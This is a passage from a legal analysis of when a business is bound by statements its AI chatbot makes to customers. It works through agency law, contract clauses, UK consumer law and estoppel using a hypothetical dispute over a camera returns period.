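The buyers, Armagas, lost because they knew that Magelssen's position did not carry the necessary authority, and their only evidence of special approval came from the two conspirators. Lord Keith held that "no representation by Mr. Magelssen can help Armagas", because the buyers needed one from Mundogas's responsible management. He accepted that an agent might have apparent authority for a particular deal that the agent's position does not cover, but thought such cases would be very rare.

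The Court of Appeal later made an exception in *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank*, summarised in Magrath's newspaper *Law Report* (1993). A regional manager had told First Energy that only head office could approve its credit agreement. He later sent a letter that amounted to an offer, and First Energy accepted it. The court held the bank to the agreement because the manager's position gave him apparent authority to communicate that head office had approved the deal, even though he could not approve it himself. Lord Justice Steyn thought that any other result would defeat the parties' reasonable expectations and ignore how banks and their business customers negotiate.

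This comes close to letting an agent vouch for its own authority, and some lawyers doubted the decision until the Privy Council approved it in *Kelly v Fraser* (2012), an appeal from Jamaica. Fraser, who ran an insurance company, had moved J$14.7 million into its pension plan. The head of the department that administered the plan wrote to confirm the transfer, but the trustees had never approved it. When the plan closed with a surplus, the trustees left the transferred money out of the calculation, which cut Fraser's share from J$6.8 million to under J$0.9 million. The Privy Council held that the department had authority to tell Fraser that everything was in order, although it had no power to approve the transfer. Pension trustees hardly ever write to members, so members have to rely on whoever writes on the trustees' behalf. *Kelly* differs from *Armagas* because the trustees had arranged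 for the department to announce their decisions.

An AI agent's claim to have approval should therefore be judged by how the firm has set up its customer service. If customers can reach the shop only through the chatbot, and staff regularly use it to pass on their decisions, then "the returns team has approved your extension" resembles the letter to Fraser. If extensions normally arrive in an email from a named employee, the same sentence is closer to Magelssen's claim. The simulated company described earlier made its agent Finance's channel to customers by requiring it to tell them that their refund requests were with Finance. The company would struggle to disown a message from the same agent that Finance had approved a refund.

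*The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot reportedly produced a coupon code after a customer spent an hour talking it into an 80% discount. The ordering system did not accept the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments. The case falls on the *Armagas* side because the coupon came from the chatbot alone and the shop's own system rejected it, even though a coupon looks more official than a sentence in a chat.

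It is less settled how much a customer can recover when the agent wrongly reports a decision by the firm. The judge in *Stavrinides* thought that someone who relies on transactional authority can enforce the deal or claim the expectation measure, while someone who relies on conduit authority can generally claim only the reliance measure. This did not affect the result, because the bank had given its manager neither kind of authority. First Energy nevertheless secured a full contract through a message reporting a decision, because the message was itself an offer. In version A, the customer can argue that the agent reported the shop's offer of 60-day terms, which would entitle her to £150 even if she would have bought the camera anyway. In version B, the agent gave her information about a sale already made, so the reliance measure is the safer assumption. Both measures give the same amount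 if she would otherwise have returned the camera in time.

### Ratification and the warranty of authority

A firm can also authorise a deal after its agent has made it, which is called ratification. If the firm learns what the agent agreed and knowingly keeps the benefit, the deal binds it as though the agent had been authorised all along. The British business avoided ratifying the deal by cancelling the order, refunding the deposit and explaining that the code was invalid. If it had read the comment and kept the deposit, the customer could have argued that the business had accepted the 80% discount.

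Silence is weaker evidence of ratification. Mondaq's *Sea Emerald SA v Prominvestbank* covers a dispute over guarantees that an employee had given on a bank's behalf. The buyer argued that the bank had ratified them by knowing about them and not objecting. The judge referred to an earlier ruling that inactivity can amount to ratification, but only if it unequivocally shows the necessary intention. Suppose a shop employee reads the camera transcript on day 25 and does nothing. The shop keeps the £400, but it would have done so under 30-day terms too, so keeping the money does little to show that it accepted the 60-day terms. An email reminding the customer that her return window closes on day 60 would show this unequivocally.

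Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, a firm may be liable if it knows that someone mistakenly believes a transaction is on its account and may act on that belief, but takes no reasonable steps to correct them. A court could apply similar reasoning to the employee who read the transcript on day 25, when the customer still had five days to return the camera.

Ratification requires knowledge, and firms with AI agents hold huge numbers of transcripts that nobody has read. Storing a promise in the agent's own system cannot count as knowledge, or every unauthorised promise would be ratified as soon as the agent made it. But a firm can choose to honour its agent's mistakes. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive whose software misquoted prices to customers and who honoured the quotes. That settles the matter for those orders, and a later part discusses when such a habit becomes the firm's policy.

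If the firm neither authorised the deal nor ratified it, an outsider who dealt with a human agent may still be able to sue the agent personally. The law treats a person who claims to act for someone else as promising that they have authority to do so. This promise is called the warranty of authority, and if it is false, the outsider can sue the agent, usually for what the deal would have been worth. The agent may also be liable to the firm. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who spends $150 on a delivery with a $100 limit and owes the principal the other $50.

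A chatbot has no assets, and nobody can sue it. The company that built it is a poor substitute defendant, because it normally tells the customer nothing about what the shop has authorised. This hardly matters for a £400 camera, since few people would sue a shop assistant over one. It matters more for the car owner who received a $20,000 offer from a dealer's chatbot for a car worth $17,000. If a court found that the chatbot had no authority, the owner could not recover the lost $3,000 from anyone.

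### Whether agency law fits software

Under a comment on section 1.04 of the Restatement, which Helms and colleagues quote, inanimate objects and animals cannot be agents. The comment classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and a malfunction, even one nobody anticipated, has the same legal consequences as that of any other instrument. In the comment's example, an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a shop, which bills the owner. If the dog starts making trips on its own, the owner must pay for that beer too, because the shopkeeper had no notice that the owner had not sent the dog.

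Some scholars want to use agency law anyway, because it already has detailed rules about what outsiders may assume and which limits on an agent's authority count against them. Chopra and White argue in a 2011 book that the law should be able to recognise artificial agents as legal persons. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that courts can apply apparent authority to chatbots without taking that step. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, also draws on agency law, though mainly to identify problems between AI agents and their users. He doubts that its usual tools of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software. Among the earlier scholars he surveys, Scholz also draws on agency doctrine, while Bellia and Bayern object to it.

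Desai and Riedl use agency law "only by analogy", for several reasons. Agency requires both sides to consent, and software cannot consent. The law also deters human agents from exceeding their authority by holding them liable, which would not deter a program. Finally, they worry that treating software like a person could lead to its becoming a legal person and so shield firms from liability.

Whether the chatbot ever agreed to work for the shop makes no difference, because the customer's dispute is with the shop. An AI agent's lack of fear is a good reason not to rely on its duties to its principal, but apparent authority exists to protect outsiders and does not depend on the agent fearing anything. The worry that a firm could use its agent as a shield is more serious, since the tribunal took Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that is an objection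 to giving AI agents legal personhood, and a court can borrow the test for apparent authority without granting it.

Desai and Riedl would rather control AI agents through the interfaces that connect them to other software. A refund system, for example, can reject a request made on day 45. That limits what the agent can do, but the agent can still tell a customer that she has 60 days. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that technical permission to take an action doesn't settle whether the agent has legal authority to take it.

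The agency and tool approaches lead to the same result when the agent gives a plausible answer about a returns period, but they can lead to different results when it makes a claim about its own authority. Under agency law, a customer can't rely on "I'm able to approve 60 days" without some support from the shop. If the chatbot is only a tool, there is no separate agent, so the sentence is the shop's own statement about what its tool may do, and the customer can rely on it if that is reasonable. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recommends agency law as protection for consumers, but it would protect her less here.

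The approaches can also differ when the agent strays outside its job, such as when a returns assistant offers to sell a camera at half price. Under agency law, the customer has to show that the shop gave the assistant a role that normally includes setting prices. The shopkeeper in the dog illustration has an easier case to make, because he wins if he had no notice of anything wrong. Helms and colleagues narrow the difference by applying a similar test to tools, asking whether customers could reasonably understand that the company had authorised the tool for that purpose. On their view, a retailer might not be bound by a chatbot's offer of free international shipping if it provided the chatbot only for tracking orders.

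## Written terms that claim priority over what was said

Even if a court accepts that the 60-day statement was the shop's own and that the chatbot had authority to make it, the shop can argue that its written terms prevail, because firms often include clauses to that effect. Some of these clauses cover statements made before the sale and others cover those made after it, so the two versions of the camera dispute can have different outcomes under the same terms.

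Assume that the customer ticked a box at the checkout to accept terms containing these clauses:

1. Customers may return goods within 30 days.
2. These terms are the entire agreement and supersede all earlier promises and representations.
3. No change to these terms is valid unless it is in writing and a director has signed it.
4. No employee, representative or automated assistant has authority to add to or change these terms.

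Clause 2 is an entire agreement clause. Clause 3 is a no-oral-modification clause, but it also rules out written changes that no director has signed. Clause 4 is a no-authority clause. A line under the chat window states that the assistant's answers may be wrong.

### Statements before the sale

Courts sometimes give a document priority even if it contains no clause like these. The parol evidence rule limits how far a party to a written contract can rely on earlier statements that add to it or contradict it. The English version is fairly weak. *Unfair contract terms* (2026), guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority, describes it as a presumption that a contractual document contains all the terms. Either side can produce evidence that the document is incomplete, such as a customer's screenshot of the chat.

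American law is stricter. Section 2-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute whose rules on sales of goods apply in almost every state, covers writings that the parties intended as the final expression of the terms they contain. Neither party can contradict those terms with evidence of an earlier agreement or of an oral agreement made at the same time. They can add consistent terms unless the court finds that they also meant the writing to be complete and exclusive. Clause 1 of the shop's terms gives 30 days for returns, so the 60-day period in the chat contradicts it. If the terms did not mention returns, the 60-day period would be a consistent addition, but clause 2 would probably still stop the customer from adding it.

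A buyer might get around section 2-202 if she was chatting with the agent while she paid. The section excludes all earlier agreements, but it excludes agreements made at the same time only if they are oral, and a typed chat is not oral. That argument would fail if she had chatted the day before.

Section 211(3) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts may help her more. It deals with standard forms, which people accept without reading. A term is not part of the agreement if the firm has reason to believe that the customer would not have accepted the form had she known the term was in it. Under the official comment, one sign of this is that the term takes away the substance of something the parties expressly agreed. A shop whose agent has just told a customer that she has 60 days has some reason to believe that she would object to 30. Unlike ratification, this rule can apply even if no one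 at the shop has read the transcript.

The Supreme Court of Arizona relied on section 211 in *Darner Motor Sales v. Universal Underwriters* (1984). A car dealer that had not read its insurance policy said the insurer's agent had assured it that the policy gave higher cover for people who leased its cars. The policy did not, but the court sent the case to trial instead of deciding it on the printed terms. But courts have mostly used section 211(3) in insurance disputes, and many states have not adopted it, so the camera customer could not count on it.

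### When an employee's words beat the print

English courts have several times preferred an employee's words to a printed form. Trans-Lex's *Curtis v. Chemical Cleaning and Dyeing Co* reproduces the report of a 1951 case in which Mrs Curtis took a white satin wedding dress to be cleaned and an assistant asked her to sign a "Receipt". When she asked why, the assistant said the cleaners would not accept liability for certain risks, such as damage to the beads and sequins. The receipt actually excluded liability for any damage. The dress came back stained, and the Court of Appeal upheld her award of £32 10s.

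Lord Justice Somervell held that the exclusion never became part of the contract. Lord Justice Denning held that a firm that misleads a customer about how far an exclusion goes, even innocently, cannot rely on it. He thought the assistant's answer was probably too imprecise to create an estoppel, but that it was still enough to defeat the clause. A vague chatbot answer could therefore have the same effect. The misunderstanding may have begun with the firm's instructions, which told staff to get signatures only for the kinds of garment that cleaning might damage without anyone's negligence. Somervell suspected the staff had not fully understood them.

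*Curtis* is of limited help to the camera customer because it only removes a clause that takes away a right the customer would otherwise have. Mrs Curtis already had the right to careful cleaning, but the camera customer has no general right to return a working camera just because she has changed her mind. If a court only struck out clause 1, she would lose the shop's 30 days without gaining 60, so she needs a case in which the employee's words added a promise.

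In *Mendelssohn v Normand* (1970), a garage attendant's spoken promise took priority over the written terms on the garage's ticket. According to Ruchi's case note *Mendelssohn v Normand Ltd [1970] 1 QB 177 (CA)*, Mendelssohn left a friend's Rolls-Royce in a hotel garage with a suitcase of jewellery on the back seat. The attendant would not let him lock the car but agreed to lock it himself after moving it. Mendelssohn came back an hour later to find the car unlocked and the suitcase gone. The ticket excluded liability for loss, and the Court of Appeal accepted that it was part of the contract because Mendelssohn had received the same ticket many times. The garage still lost because the attendant's promise contradicted the ticket.

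Alexi, a legal research company, quotes a legal text that explains why this rule makes sense for standard forms. If a firm gets a customer to sign by saying something inconsistent with the form, it has no "reasonable expectation of the other party's assent" to the part of the form that is inconsistent with what it said. Section 211(3) is based on much the same idea.

In *Evans v Andrea Merzario* (1976), an English company imported machines from Italy through forwarding agents. The machines could rust on deck, so they had always travelled below. When the forwarders wanted to switch to containers, their representative assured the company that the containers would also go below deck. The forwarders' printed conditions let them choose the method of transport. A container later travelled on deck and fell into the sea. The Court of Appeal held the forwarders liable because the oral assurance overrode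 the printed conditions.

None of these cases shows that spoken words defeat an entire agreement clause. A few years after *Evans*, Lord Denning remarked that the cases in which a promise had defeated such a clause were "legion". In the UK Supreme Court's *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), Lord Sumption found that there had been no such cases at the time. Denning had cited only *Evans*, which Sumption regarded as an estoppel case about a different sort of clause.

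### What an entire agreement clause leaves alone

An entire agreement clause covers promises made before the contract, and English courts routinely enforce such clauses between businesses. A judge quoted by the UK Supreme Court said the clause stops a party from "threshing through the undergrowth" of the negotiations for a chance remark to sue on. A separate agreement that the customer has paid for usually remains enforceable. In the camera example, if the agent had sold the customer a 60-day returns option for £10, clause 2 would probably not cancel it. But she paid only for the camera, so if the contract were between two businesses, clause 2 would defeat a claim that the shop had promised 60 days.

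A written term that claims priority over what was said would not automatically defeat a claim that the agent gave false information. Allen & Overy's *Misrepresentations not covered by entire agreement clause* describes *AXA Sun Life v Campbell Martin* (2011), in which an insurer sued four of its representatives. They replied that AXA's false statements and promises had led them to sign. AXA pointed to a clause under which the agreement superseded any prior "promises, agreements, representations, undertakings or implications".

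The Court of Appeal held that this clause covered AXA's alleged promises but did not exclude liability for misrepresentation. The word "representations" appeared among words about contractual obligations, so it probably referred to statements that might otherwise have become terms. To exclude liability for misrepresentation, a firm must state clearly that nobody made any representations, that the other party did not rely on any, or that it accepts no liability for them.

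The agent's exact wording therefore matters. "Our returns period is 60 days" is a statement of fact about the shop's policy, and clause 2 does not prevent a claim that it was false. "I'll give you 60 days" is a promise, and as Allen & Overy note, a promise counts as a false statement of fact only if the speaker never meant to keep it. That test of intent would be awkward to apply to a chatbot. If clause 2 removes the promise and leaves only the misrepresentation, a customer who would have bought the camera anyway gets nothing instead of £150.

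A shop could close this gap by adding a declaration that the customer has not relied on anything its assistant said. English courts have enforced such declarations between businesses, although a statute requires them to be reasonable. AXA's clause passed a similar test because the representatives were financial advisers used to written agreements. A declaration is much weaker with consumers. The CMA cites an older case for the rule that a declaration has no legal force unless the person receiving it believed it and acted on it. A shop that urges customers to ask its assistant about returns would struggle to show that it believed they had ignored the answers.

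The tariff that Air Canada did not produce in *Moffatt* may have contained a clause giving its written terms priority over what was said. Kelvin Low raised this possibility in a mailing-list exchange that appears in Daly (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, and wondered whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada.

### Statements after the sale

In version B the agent gives the answer on day 20, after the contract is formed. The parol evidence rule and clause 2 don't apply to later statements, so the shop has to rely on clause 3.

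In *Rock Advertising*, a company renting serviced offices in London had fallen more than £12,000 behind on its fees. Its director phoned the landlord's credit controller and proposed spreading the arrears over the rest of the term. The trial judge found that she agreed and had apparent authority to do so. Her boss then rejected the plan, and the landlord locked the company out. The contract required all variations to be in writing and signed for both parties.

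The UK Supreme Court enforced that requirement, so the telephone agreement had no effect. The Court of Appeal had reasoned that by agreeing to a change orally, the parties had also agreed to drop the clause. Lord Sumption replied that people who ignore such a clause have most likely forgotten about it. Statutes often require agreements to take a particular form, and he saw no reason why parties could not impose such a requirement on themselves. He added that these clauses help businesses by making it harder to undermine a written contract with alleged conversations, preventing disputes about what the parties said, and helping companies enforce internal limits on who can agree to changes.

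The first two reasons are weak if there is a complete transcript of what an AI agent said. The third is stronger, since a firm may have thousands of conversations a day that no employee reads. But Sumption's main argument was that the parties had agreed to the clause, and that argument does not depend on how good the records are.

Lord Briggs agreed with the result for a narrower reason. He thought parties could drop the clause orally if they did so expressly or if the circumstances made it strictly necessary to infer that they had. Suppose the agent tells the customer, "Our terms say a director has to sign, but I'm waiving that for you." On Briggs's view, this waiver could be effective if the agent had authority to make it, while on Sumption's the customer would need to rely on estoppel, which the next part covers. Briggs thought such cases very unlikely because people who notice the clause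 would write the change down. But language models often produce answers that please the user and can read the terms during a chat, so they may make such cases more common.

The traditional American rule is the opposite of Sumption's. In a 1919 New York case, Judge Cardozo wrote that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it", and that the parties can change a clause forbidding oral changes like any other. Courts in Australia and Canada have taken the same approach.

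For sales of goods, section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code replaces the traditional rule and enforces a clause in a signed agreement that requires changes to be in a signed writing. If the clause is on a form supplied by a merchant, the consumer must have signed that clause separately. Ticking one box to accept all the shop's terms probably does not meet that requirement. Even if the clause is valid, an attempted oral change can still operate as a waiver.

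Section 2-209 also solves the customer's other problem in version B, because a change to a contract for the sale of goods needs no consideration. She would still have to show that "you have 60 days" was an agreement to change the terms rather than a mistaken description of them. If the camera cost $500 or more, the Code's separate requirement of a signed writing for larger sales might also apply to the changed contract.

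Consideration remains a problem in England. The lower courts in *Rock Advertising* thought that the landlord had received enough in return, since the new schedule made it more likely to be paid. The UK Supreme Court left the point open, noting that the lower courts' view is hard to reconcile with a House of Lords decision of 1884. The camera customer could argue that the shop benefited from the chance that she would keep the camera. That seems a slight benefit, and an English court might well reject the argument.

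### Whether a chat counts as signed writing

A typed chat is almost certainly writing, because it consists of visible words that both sides can keep. It is less clear whether anyone has signed it. English judges ask whether a name or mark was included to authenticate the message. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), a court accepted an automatic email footer as a signature because someone had deliberately set up the email program to add the solicitor's name. In *Mehta v J Pereira Fernandes* (2006), the court held that the sender's address at the top of an email was not a signature.

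Messages from a shop's chatbot often carry a label such as "Ada, Returns Team". The shop chose the label, as the solicitor's firm chose its footer, but it mainly shows who is speaking, as an email address does. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic signature can be any symbol or process that a person attaches to a record or adopts with the intent to sign it. As with the intention to contract, a court would have to find that intent in how the shop had set up the chatbot. The court could find it more easily if the chatbot sends a formal confirmation with a reference number than if it answers a casual question.

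This uncertainty could hurt a firm whose clause requires only "signed writing", because its AI agent might meet that requirement hundreds of times a day. Clause 3 avoids the problem by requiring a director's signature, which no message from Ada can supply. But stricter formalities are harder to justify to a consumer.

### No-authority clauses and warnings

Clause 4 applies to statements made before and after the sale. It notifies customers that the agent cannot make promises for the firm, so its legal effect differs from that of an exclusion of liability. In *Overbrooke Estates v Glencombe Properties* (1974), an auction catalogue included a notice that the auctioneers had no authority to make representations about the property. The High Court treated this as a public limit on their authority, so the seller was not responsible for what the auctioneers told a buyer.

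An auction buyer can be expected to study the catalogue, but a camera buyer is unlikely to read as far as clause 4 of a shop's terms, and a limit she does not know about does not bind her. The clause also fits poorly with the view that a chatbot is only a tool through which the shop speaks, because the shop would then be denying its own authority to say what it has just said.

The warning under the chat window is more visible, but to exclude liability it must at least come to the customer's attention. In *Mendelssohn v Normand Ltd*, the garage also had a notice at its reception desk, which drivers saw only when they came to pay. A digest of the case quotes Lord Denning's view that a notice becomes part of the contract only if it is so prominent that the customer "must be taken to have known of it and agreed with it". A line of small grey text might fail that test. Even a prominent warning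 can be too general to displace a specific answer, since a customer who reads that answers "may be wrong" does not learn that this answer is wrong or that the real period is 30 days.

A warning that excludes nothing can still weaken her claim by giving her a reason to doubt the answer. A later part covers this.

### Consumer law

UK consumer law sometimes reverses the priority that these clauses try to establish. Under section 50 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, anything that a trader, or someone on its behalf, says or writes to a consumer about the trader or the service can become a term of a contract for services. It does so if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to enter the contract or when making a later decision about the service.

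The rule for later decisions would solve the problem in version B if the customer had bought a service. Suppose the shop also runs photography classes, and its terms allow cancellation up to seven days before a class. After she books, the agent tells her that she can cancel up to the day before, so she delays her decision. Under section 50 the agent's answer becomes a term, even if she gives nothing in return for it. According to the CMA, the Act prohibits entire agreement clauses in services contracts, so the shop cannot rely on one.

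Under section 50 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, a trader's statement is subject to any qualification the trader said or wrote on the same occasion, and to any change the consumer has expressly agreed to. The Act's official notes explain that a consumer should not be able to rely on information that the trader clearly qualified when giving it. The shop would argue that its warning under the chat window, "Answers may be wrong", was such a qualification. But that warning hardly qualifies an answer about cancellation, whereas "Classes in December have a seven-day limit" clearly does. If the general warning were enough, every firm could avoid section 50 with one sentence.

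The camera is goods, however, so section 50 does not cover its sale. Willett, in *Provisions on services contracts in the CRA 2015*, notes that the rules cover services supplied along with goods, but a right to return the camera is hard to describe as a service. For goods, section 12 of the Act turns certain information that a trader must give before a sale into terms of the contract. Whether that information includes a voluntary returns period is debatable. Even if it does, the shop gave the customer two periods, 30 days in its terms and 60 in the chat, and section 12 has no rule for choosing between them.

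Her better argument is that the shop's protective clauses are unfair. Under the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stands. Paragraph 17 of the Act's list of terms that may be unfair, often called the grey list, covers terms that limit a trader's obligation "to respect commitments undertaken by the trader's agents" or make the trader's commitments depend on a formality. Clauses 3 and 4 fit that description almost exactly.

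The shop might object that paragraph 17 does not apply to clause 4 because a chatbot is not legally an agent. That objection would not help it much, because a clause that lets a trader disown statements made through its own tool is harder to defend than one that lets it disown those of an overeager clerk. The list is also only illustrative, so a court can find a term unfair even if it is not listed.

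The CMA guidance, published in July 2026, says that entire agreement terms are more likely to be unfair if they let a trader disown statements on which a consumer relied reasonably and in good faith. Its examples are terms that deny employees or agents authority to make binding statements, allow changes only in writing, or require a director's signature. It also lists "No verbal agreements will be honoured" as wording unlikely to be fair. Clauses 2, 3 and 4 are all more likely to be unfair under this guidance. The CMA prefers wording in which the company accepts responsibility for commitments by its authorised agents and asks customers to get changes in writing, which a customer with a chat transcript has already done.

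A firm can still set narrow limits. The guidance accepts a statement that staff "are not authorised or qualified" to do a particular kind of extra work, but adds that the firm may need to make sure its employees know not to do it. By analogy, the shop's notice that the assistant cannot change the returns policy could be fair as long as the shop also stops the assistant from offering extensions.

The Act also applies the fairness test to warnings outside the contract, because consumer notices include announcements that appear to restrict a trader's liability. The CMA considers it unlikely to be fair for a car dealer to disclaim the accuracy of any mileage reading that it has not confirmed in writing. It also says that consumers are generally entitled to rely on free advice that comes with a purchase, and that traders must take care in giving it. A chatbot's answers about returns fit that description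 well.

In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority published separate guidance on AI agents, which requires firms to answer questions about prices, products and rights accurately. If an agent keeps giving wrong information about cancellation rights, the firm should quickly change its prompts or workflows. The guidance does not suggest that a firm can put up a warning instead. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the March guidance is not legally binding, and the July guidance also leaves interpretation of the Act to the courts. However, the fines mentioned earlier also apply to unfair terms.

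### The camera under all these terms

| Device | Version A: 60 days before the sale | Version B: 60 days on day 20 | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parol evidence rule | Applies, strictly in the US | Does not apply | Evidence that the document is incomplete; section 211(3) in some states; misrepresentation |
| Entire agreement clause | Blocks the promise | Does not apply | Unfairness to a consumer; a separate paid agreement; a claim for misrepresentation |
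| No-oral-modification clause | Does not apply | Blocks the change | Unfairness to a consumer; lack of a separate signature in the US; waiver or estoppel |
| No-authority clause | Applies if she knew of it | Applies if she knew of it | Unfairness to a consumer; burial in terms nobody reads |
| Warning about answers | May weaken her claim | May weaken her claim | Lack of prominence; vagueness; unfairness |

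In version A, a British consumer has a good chance of winning. Clauses 2 and 4 are probably unfair, so the remaining conflict is between the printed 30 days and the agent's 60, and *Mendelssohn* and *Evans* support the agent's statement if it was a promise. She would then get £150 even if she would have bought the camera anyway. If a photography business bought the same camera, clause 2 would probably be valid and the business would have to sue for misrepresentation. An American consumer could be in a similar position to the business, because section 2-202 may keep the promise out of the contract whether or not clause 2 is fair.

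In version B, the American consumer is better off than the British one. The shop never got her separate signature on clause 3, and she needs no consideration for a change to the terms. She therefore wins if the agent's answer amounted to an agreement to change them. The British consumer can probably defeat clause 3 as unfair, but she gave the shop no consideration for the extra 30 days. Her best remaining argument is that she let the deadline pass because of what the agent told her.

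## How estoppel, waiver and reformation can hold the firm to the statement

In version B, contract law is unlikely to help the British customer, because she gave the shop nothing in return for the extra 30 days. A court may still use equity to stop the shop from relying on a deadline that its agent led her to miss.

A leading English case, *Hughes v Metropolitan Railway* (1877), also involved a missed deadline. A landlord gave his tenant six months to make repairs, but they then discussed a sale of the lease and the tenant put off the work. When the talks failed, the landlord tried to evict the tenant for missing the original date, and the House of Lords refused to let him. The deadline stayed in force, but the landlord could not rely on it after leading the tenant to think it was on hold.

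### Statements of fact

The customer's choice of doctrine depends on what the agent wrote. "Our returns period is 60 days" describes an existing policy, so the relevant doctrine is estoppel by representation. Justice Brennan of the High Court of Australia set out the test in *Waltons Stores (Interstate) Ltd v Maher* (1988). The firm must have led the customer to assume that something was true, knowing or intending that she would act on it. She must have acted on it, and she must stand to lose if the firm can contradict it. The court then decides the case as if the assumption were true.

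The customer would claim her £400 under the shop's returns clause, read as if it gave 60 days. Her right to the money comes from that clause, and the estoppel only stops the shop from relying on the true period. Brennan gave the example of a wife who agreed to sell her husband's property without his authority. The husband could not deny her authority, so he had to complete the sale. In another of his examples, the estoppel concerned whether a late claim under a fire policy was valid, so the assumption can include a point of law, such as whether a deadline has passed.

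In *Jorden v Money* (1854), the House of Lords confined this doctrine to statements of existing fact, so it doesn't cover a promise such as "I'll take it back until day 60".

### Promises in English law

Promissory estoppel partly fills that gap. Denning revived it as a trial judge in the *High Trees* case (1947), in which a landlord had halved the rent on a block of flats during the war. Denning thought the landlord could not later collect the other half for the war years, even though the tenant had given nothing in return for the reduction. The doctrine requires that the speaker intended the promise to affect the parties' legal relations and that the other side acted on it.

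English courts treat promissory estoppel as a defence. In *Combe v Combe*, four years after *High Trees*, Denning held that an estoppel can form only part of a claim. He thought consideration was "too firmly fixed to be overthrown by a side-wind". If reliance alone were enough, anyone who had acted on a promise they had given nothing for could sue on it.

The camera customer may still be able to rely on estoppel even though she is the one suing, because the shop's terms already gave her a right to return the camera and the shop's only answer is that she used it too late. A claimant whose right comes from a source other than the estoppel may use estoppel to meet such a defence. The shop would reply that her right lasted 30 days and she is asking for a new one. That reply is fairly weak in version B, because the 30 days were still running when the agent spoke, as the six months were in *Hughes*.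 It would be much stronger if the agent had first answered on day 35, or if the shop had never accepted change-of-mind returns and the agent had invented them. In England, an agent that extends a deadline is therefore more likely to bind the firm than one that invents a benefit.

If the clause requiring a director's signature were valid against her, she would also need more than the informal promise itself, according to Lord Sumption in *Rock Advertising*.

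She must also show that the agent's answer influenced her. Estates Gazette reports a case in which a tenant tried to hold a landlord to a representation about his flat. The judge found that the tenant had been convinced all along that nobody could remove him, so he had not relied on the representation, and he lost the flat. A customer who had already decided to keep her camera would fail for the same reason.

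### Waiver, and how to withdraw one

Waiver is a party's choice not to insist on a right. It overlaps heavily with promissory estoppel, but a court considering waiver starts with what the firm chose to give up. If the agent wrote "The terms give you 30 days, but we'll accept it until day 60", the firm waived the deadline, provided the agent had authority to waive it. If the agent wrote "Our returns period is 60days", it misdescribed the deadline and the firm gave nothing up, so estoppel by representation fits better.

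A firm can often take back such a concession. In *Ajayi v Briscoe*, the Privy Council held that someone who has promised not to enforce a right can resume it by giving reasonable notice, which need not be formal. The notice must give the other side a fair chance to return to their earlier position, and the promise becomes final only if they cannot return to it.

Suppose the shop emails the customer on day 25 to say that the agent was wrong and she must return the camera by day 30. She still has time to do so, so the email probably ends the estoppel. If the shop discovers the mistake on day 40, it can no longer hold her to day 30, but it could give her a new deadline. Giving her ten more days would restore the time she had left when she asked. If she then waited until day 55, she would probably lose. Correcting the agent's prompt alone is not enough, because she would not know about the correction.

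The American rule for sales of goods is similar. Under section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a party can retract a waiver of a future obligation by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has changed position so much that retraction would be unjust.

### Promises that can support a claim

American courts once refused to enforce promises made for nothing in return, even when people had moved home because of them. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* reprints *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, in which a man wrote to his brother's widow in 1840 offering her a place to raise her family. She gave up her home and moved more than sixty miles. Two years later he put her in an uncomfortable house in the woods, and then made her leave that too. A jury awarded her $200, but Alabama's highest court reversed the judgment because his promise was a gift.

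Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts would now let her sue. It grew out of cases about pledges to churches and schools that had started building on the strength of them. Under section 90, a promise is binding if:

1. the person making it should reasonably expect it to lead someone to act or hold back;
2. it does so; and
3. only enforcement can avoid injustice.

The court may limit the remedy "as justice requires".

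Version B fits this well. A shop should expect a customer who asks about a deadline to act on the answer, and the customer held off returning the camera because of it. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, the time limit for suing has passed when a defendant asks an injured man to drop his lawsuit and start again in another court. The man does so, and the defendant cannot then rely on the time limit.

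Another illustration in the Restatement suggests that an agent's mistaken statement about the shop's policy can count as a promise, even if the shop objects that its agent promised nothing. A distributor wrongly tells an applicant that a radio manufacturer has accepted him as a dealer and that he will soon receive 30 radios. The applicant spends $1,150 getting ready, then gets neither the dealership nor the radios. The Restatement treats the mistaken report as a promise, but the distributor owes only the $1,150. If the distributor had deliberately misled him with the manufacturer's approval, and had required him to buy a dead dealer's assets, the manufacturer would also owe his lost profit on the radios. An AI agent's honest mistake is closer to the first case, in which the applicant recovers only what he spent.

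*Waltons* was the turning point in Australia. Waltons, a retailer, was negotiating under time pressure to lease a shop that Mr and Mrs Maher would build to its specifications. Its solicitor wrote that he believed Waltons would approve the final changes, and that he would tell the Mahers' solicitor the next day if it objected to any. He sent no objection, and the Mahers signed and returned their copy. Waltons then began to reconsider its retail strategy and told its solicitor to "go slow". It knew in December that Mr Maher was demolishing a sound building on the site, but it said nothing until January. By then he had poured two-fifths of the concrete slab and laid more than half the brickwork.

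Waltons had never signed, so there was no contract. The High Court of Australia nevertheless held it liable for damages as if it had gone through with the lease. Brennan saw no logic in protecting people who rely on a promise not to enforce an old right while refusing to protect those who rely on a promise of a new one. He required six things:

1. The claimant assumed that a legal relationship existed, or expected one from which the defendant could not withdraw.
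2. The defendant induced that belief.
3. The claimant acted or held back because of it.
4. The defendant knew or intended that the claimant would do so.
5. The claimant will suffer if the belief proves false.
6. The defendant has not prevented that harm, either by fulfilling the expectation or in some other way.

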